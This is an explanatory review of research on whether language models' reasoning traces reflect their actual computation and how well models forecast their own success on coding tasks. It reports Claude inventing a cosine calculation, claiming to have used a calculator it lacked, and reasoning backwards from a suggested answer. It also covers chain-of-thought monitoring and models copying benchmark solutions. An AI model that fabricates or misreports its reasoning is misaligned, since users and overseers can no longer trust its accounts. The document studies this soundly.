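The model could not work out the cosine of 23,423. In one trace it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one. In another version, the prompt included a claim that somebody had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. The same change did not affect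 its answer for the square root, which was always 8.

A reader could not tell from the style of the text which of these calculations had taken place. Agents that use tools provide better evidence, because the software usually records every search and calculation. If a booking assistant writes that it checked the closing times of all seven attractions, the traveller can look for seven searches in that record. A missing search would be good evidence that the check didn't happen, unless the assistant already had the times.

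These are individual cases, so they don't show how often models misreport their reasoning. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Anthropic adds that even for a prompt of a few dozen words, understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort, so nobody could yet use this method to examine a model's full reasoning trace for planning a week in Japan.

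### Plans that don't appear in the text

The same methods can reveal planning that a model never writes down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

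In at least some poems, the model therefore chose a word first and then wrote towards it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have failed to detect the planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. They counted a feature as evidence of planning if it met two conditions:

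- It points towards a later word that the model hasn't written yet.
- Suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word on the way, and removes the planned word from the output.

Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only once the model reached the last word, so it seems to have improvised the rhyme.

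The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1 because it starts counting at 0. The model already represented that "1" when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature representing "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

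A model's plan could also be wrong. In another task, the model had to write a program that calculates tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. An earlier version of Gemma that hadn't been trained to follow instructions prepared for two formulas and used the wrong one, which gives 5 balls instead of 10 for a pyramid three layers high. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong formula, the model wrote the right one.

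"Planning" has a much narrower meaning in these studies than it does for a trip or a block puzzle. A model that picks "rabbit" in advance has chosen a word to aim for, but it hasn't checked that a series of actions is possible. The findings show that models can look ahead, which counts against the view that they only choose the next word. The studies provide little evidence about whether a model can produce a valid ten-step plan.

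They also show how little a reader can infer from the finished text. Both couplets rhyme and make sense, yet one model planned its rhyme and the other apparently didn't. Similarly, an itinerary that ends at the airport on 7 October might come from a model that worked back from the flight, or from one that worked forward day by day and happened to finish in the right place. The first model would probably cope better if the flight moved to the morning. The traveller could test this by asking for a plan with a morning flight, which would be more informative than rereading the original plan.

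### Traces that people find easy to read

If traces mainly help the model, the most useful ones may not be the easiest to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of traces for questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. They used DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote from those traces, and short correct traces that a program produced by picking out the relevant facts.

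Three of the four models answered most accurately after training on DeepSeek-R1's own traces. The researchers also had 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, read five examples and rate them from 1 to 5. (The paper's introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but the rest of the paper describes four groups.) The table shows some of the ratings.

| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | "No major gaps" | Mental demand |
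|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Produced by a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

People found DeepSeek-R1's traces the hardest to follow, but those traces were usually the best for training, and the traces people rated highest were among the worst. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve a model's performance and should produce separate explanations for users.

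The experiment doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace more helpful. DeepSeek-R1's traces are long and may give a small model more worked steps to learn from, while the program's traces contain little beyond the relevant facts. The experiment also tested traces as training material for other models, not whether they accurately report DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning.

The ratings are still useful for understanding readers. Bhambri and colleagues use the label "faithfulness" for two questions, the one about gaps and one about whether the reasoning matches the given facts. People rated the post-hoc explanations above DeepSeek-R1's own traces on both questions, much as participants in the study by Palod and colleagues found such explanations more helpful. Readers couldn't have known how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers, so their ratings could only reflect how complete and consistent the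 text looked, which is much closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A company that asks users whether an explanation is faithful will have the same problem.

Better presentation can make a trace easier to follow without making it more faithful. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that turns raw traces into interactive diagrams. Users found the raw text demanding to check, and one said the diagram let them see "the logic behind the steps". Another said that trust comes from understanding how the model got its result. But a diagram of a trace shows the logic of the text, which may differ from how the model got its result. If the model had worked backwards from a hint, as Claude did with the cosine, the diagram would make the made-up calculation easier to follow.

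### When a model needs its trace

Much of the evidence against traces comes from tasks that the model could do without them. For example, Claude answered 36 + 59 in a single word before anyone asked it to explain. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that traces don't record every step, but argues that recording every step is a very demanding standard. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that a model can use for tasks that take a lot of memory or planning.

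The whiteboard comparison supports this view. The person at the whiteboard can solve an easy problem within ten seconds and write anything at all while doing so. If the problem takes an hour, they have to write the intermediate results on the board because they have nowhere else to keep them. Similarly, a model may be able to track three blocks without writing anything, but with thirty it may have to write down their positions as it goes, and a reader can then check them.

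Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning trace. Agarwal and colleagues describe two methods from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, which are to cut the trace short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same either way, it probably didn't depend on the trace. For a plan, a researcher could change "yellow is on red" to "yellow is on the table" halfway through the trace. If the model then leaves out the move that takes yellow off red, the plan depended on that sentence.

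This would be a better test of a trace's value than checking whether it mentions every influence, because it measures what the plan depends on and not just how the next sentence begins. It also allows for differences between tasks, since the same model's plan might depend on the trace for a week-long trip but not for a day trip.

This argument has limits, because a task can be too hard for the model even with a trace. In the cosine example, the model couldn't do the calculation, so its trace contained an invented one. Users therefore can't assume that a trace is reliable just because the task is hard. The trace may contain real interim results if the model can barely manage the task, or false ones in the same style if it can't manage the task at all, so users still have to check the results to tell which they are.

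METR asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor their models in practice, and concluded from its experiments that they might. A developer can collect thousands of traces, compare them with what the models did, and learn which phrases tend to precede a failure. A traveller faces a different question, with only one trace and no record to compare it with.

Many users don't see the trace. Bhambri and colleagues point out that OpenAI's gpt-oss models write a separate summary for people to read. The ratings above suggest that a summary is easier to follow, but it can leave out interim results that the model needed. The best argument for learning from a trace is that the model couldn't have done the task without writing it, and this argument doesn't apply to the summary.

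## Studies of models' forecasts of their own success

A traveller who can't judge the booking assistant from its plan or reasoning can ask it how likely it is to succeed. The answer is a self-forecast, and its calibration and discrimination matter as they do for a person's confidence. Researchers have mostly tested self-forecasts on programming, where automatic tests can check whether the work succeeded, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to planning a week in Japan.

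### Forecasting a single task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems. Each model first estimated how likely it was to solve a problem in one attempt, then attempted it separately. The forecasting prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a failure after a positive forecast would have serious consequences. The researchers turned off reasoning in the reasoning models, which could otherwise have solved the problem before giving a forecast.

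Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues found no improvement with capability in the other two families.

### Choosing which jobs to take

In the second experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row. A contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned whether its program had worked. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, so that a model could solve half of them on average. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one with perfect foresight would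 earn 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. But some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and earned much more. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

The models that earned more had become only slightly better at telling which contracts they could fulfil. But if a model's forecasts already rank contracts usefully, it can earn more just by declining those it rates lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can fulfil five of ten contracts, and that each earns $1 if fulfilled and loses $1 if not. The model gives six contracts a 90% chance of success and can fulfil four of them. It gives the other four a 70% chance and can fulfil one. All ten look profitable on these forecasts,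 but accepting them all earns nothing overall. Accepting only the six rated 90% earns $4 and loses $2, for a profit of $2.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions were rational given their forecasts. For each level of winnings w, they looked for a threshold p such that the model accepted contracts rated above p and declined the rest. Nearly all decisions fitted such thresholds. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so if u(w) is the value of having won w dollars,

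p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A threshold of 50% means that losing a dollar matters as much as winning one, and a threshold of 80% means that it matters four times as much. The models' thresholds implied risk aversion, and the researchers concluded that inflated forecasts, rather than irrational choices, caused the poor decisions.

This conclusion is plausible, but the test is not very strict. The models gave the forecast and the decision in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to match. The researchers also checked that u increases with winnings, but this follows from the equation for any threshold between 0% and 100%. A high threshold also doesn't have to mean risk aversion. A model whose 80% forecasts come true only half the time would be right to decline anything it forecasts below 80%, even if it weighed gains and losses equally.

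A user can apply the same idea to an assistant, but has to keep a record of its forecasts and results for similar jobs. If half the jobs succeed when the assistant forecasts an 80% chance of success, the user can treat that forecast as 50%.

### Forecasts during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts improve once they have started working on a problem. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. To solve a problem, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per problem, and gave a new forecast after each one.

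All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten, the final forecasts separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones did. The Sonnet models' forecasts improved in this respect at first, because confidence rose quickly on problems the models went on to solve. But confidence also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

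*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but not run its code. The table shows the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

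| When the model gave the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After seeing the finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
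| After looking for bugs in the patch | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the models' confidence fell during the work, unlike that of the Sonnet models in the previous study. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model evaluate unfinished work and look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters.

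As the forecasts fell, they came closer to the actual success rates, but the drops mostly did not show which tasks would fail. Claude's forecasts fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed. Only Gemini's forecasts became better at distinguishing successes from failures later in the work. A traveller who sees an assistant's confidence drop halfway through a set of bookings therefore has little reason to think that this trip is more likely to fail than others.

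### When the finished work looks plausible

For all three models, forecasts made before any work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after seeing the finished patch (a set of changes to the code), even though the patch contains much more information than the task description. None of the differences was statistically significant. The agreement between the models is also weak evidence, because if seeing the patch made no difference, three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time.

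Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch leads a model to stop considering the task's difficulties. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the model forecast a 45% chance of success and listed the biggest risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The patch filled in a name and the logic around it looked sound, so the model raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

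An assistant could make the same mistake when planning a trip. It may first say that it doesn't know whether a bus runs to Mount Fuji on a given day, then write an itinerary that lists a bus at 9:10. The question now seems settled, although nobody has checked the timetable. A user could ask for the main risks before seeing the plan, then check whether the plan resolves each one or only adds an unverified detail.

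However, the case isn't typical. Seeing the patch raised GPT's average forecast by only about 3 points, and lowered Claude's by about 3 and Gemini's by 22. Patches may have raised the forecasts for some failing tasks and lowered them for others, but the forecasts were already much too high before any patch existed.

### Asking the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the models to search for problems in the patch before giving a forecast. This lowered the average forecast for all three. The share of failed patches that had been given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

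A general loss of confidence could explain this, as in the psychology experiments. The researchers therefore compared how far the forecasts fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't.

| Model | Fall for patches that worked | Fall for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

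The search lowered GPT's forecasts for good and bad patches alike, and made them no more useful for identifying failures. Subtracting 12 points from every forecast would have had the same effect. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for bad patches than for good ones, as they should if the search is useful, but neither difference was statistically significant.

When a search for bugs helps, it can find a specific fault that somebody can check. One patch for OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, added an identifier to the list of data the program should fetch. After an ordinary review, the forecast was an 85% chance of success. The search for bugs found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its results. The forecast fell to 25%, and the patch did fail. A user who asks an assistant to look for problems should probably pay more attention to faults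 like this than to the new percentage.

Asking several models doesn't easily solve the problem either. Before any work, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. After the search for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouring their own work can't explain the general overconfidence.

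### How much of the gap comes from faulty tests?

These results are reliable only if the benchmark correctly records which patches work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The company's automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and its human reviewers judged 34.1% to be. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject solutions that work. A model that forecast success on such a task may have been right even if the benchmark recorded a failure.

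Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks in the study were broken, and all the recorded successes came from the other 70. In the most extreme case, the models solved all 30 broken tasks but the tests marked every solution as a failure. A more moderate assumption is that they solved broken tasks at the same rate as sound ones, which for GPT would be 35 out of 70, or 50%. Neither OpenAI nor Kaddour and colleagues made these calculations.

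| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Published success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success rate under the moderate assumption | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Success rate in the extreme case | 65% | 52% | 57% |

The extreme case, which counts all 30 broken tasks as solved, reduces the calibration gap from 38 points to 8 for GPT, from 55 to 25 for Gemini and from 34 to 4 for Claude. This is an upper bound, and the real correction is probably much smaller, because models that solve only a minority of tasks are unlikely to have solved every broken one. In addition, between 4.1% and 9.4% of tasks have tests that let incomplete solutions pass, so some recorded successes may have been failures. Under the moderate assumption, the gaps are still 23 points for GPT, 46 for Gemini and 22 for Claude.

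The estimate of 30% is also uncertain. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, which would reduce the largest possible correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. If the models in this study also copied solutions, their real success rates were lower than measured and their overconfidence was greater.

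SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so correcting for them could raise a model's success rate by at most 16 points. But OpenAI also found that the newer models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, which raises their scores. The same forecasts might therefore be even less accurate on new problems.

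The contract experiment may have the same weakness, although it used different problems. Half of its contracts came from problems that every model had failed. Problems with faulty tests are likely to end up in that group, but nobody has reported how many did.

The audits are a good reason to doubt the exact size of the overconfidence, but correcting the tests would improve discrimination less than calibration. Under the moderate assumption, 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really successes. If its forecasts for those 15 were like its forecasts for its other successes, correcting the labels would raise its AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

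### Are people any better?

No people took part in these coding experiments. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues compared people and chatbots on other tasks, including a game like Pictionary. After five practice drawings, 164 people tried to recognise 20 quick sketches. They predicted their score beforehand and estimated it afterwards, without being told which guesses were right. ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old, played 30 times each.

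| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People and ChatGPT were about equally overconfident before the game. Afterwards, people's estimates were slightly more accurate, while both chatbots' estimates were much too high. Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches but estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people, unlike chatbots, can use their experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, to judge how well they did. This would fit the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people lowered their ratings after struggling to explain something.

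People didn't learn much from playing the game. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives the example of people who predict 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate 16. In the actual game, the average estimate fell by only 0.2. Individual accuracy improved more clearly, with estimates off by 2.95 sketches before the game and 2.36 after it.

People and chatbots were also about equally good at telling which of their guesses were right, with an AUROC of 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. These figures are higher than those for the coding agents, perhaps because a sketch takes one guess while a patch depends on many decisions. Chatbots aren't always overconfident. When ChatGPT predicted the results of American football games, it expected to get 67.1% right and got 66.4%.

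People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, because their confidence falls more slowly than their success rate as tasks get harder. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that the confidence of three older models was even less sensitive to difficulty. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of success will look badly overconfident on a benchmark where it succeeds 30% of the time, but well calibrated on one where it succeeds 70% of the time. The large gaps between predicted and actual success on SWE-bench Pro may therefore overstate how overconfident the same models would be on easier tasks.

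### Newer models

Models were still overconfident in more recent tests. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success at tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The gap between forecast and actual success ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but the gaps still grew by 2 to 3 points.

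Better models may have smaller gaps between their estimated and actual success simply because they fail less often. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had coding agents recreate existing programs and then score their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their scores were only weakly related to how well they had done on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself. However, Opus 5's actual score was 96.8%, so it could have overrated itself by at most 3.2 points on average.

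The agents' forecasts of how long they would take were wrong in a different way, because they were too high on average. GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes and took 17.5, while Opus 4.8 predicted 99 and took 85. People more often underestimate how long their work will take. Both models predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of how long the tasks took. A habit of giving a standard answer would explain these forecasts better than general optimism would, and it might also explain why forecasts of success vary so little between easy and hard tasks.

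*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often newer models accept wrong work and reject correct work when they act as reviewers. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of wrong work, compared with 77.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it also rejected 58.4% of correct work, compared with 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The AUROC for these decisions is about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Astra. Like GPT-5.2-Codex when it searched for bugs, Astra rejected more work but was hardly any better at telling wrong work from correct work.

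*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and recommends using the scores only for ranking unless they are first adjusted to match actual results. Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. This made their early forecasts more informative without making the agents less successful.

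The improvement was mainly in predicting which tasks an agent would fail, not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A travel agency could use such forecasts to learn that its assistant is bad at planning trips with many fixed dates, and have a person plan those trips instead. The forecasts would be less helpful to a traveller choosing between two itineraries from the assistant for the same week.
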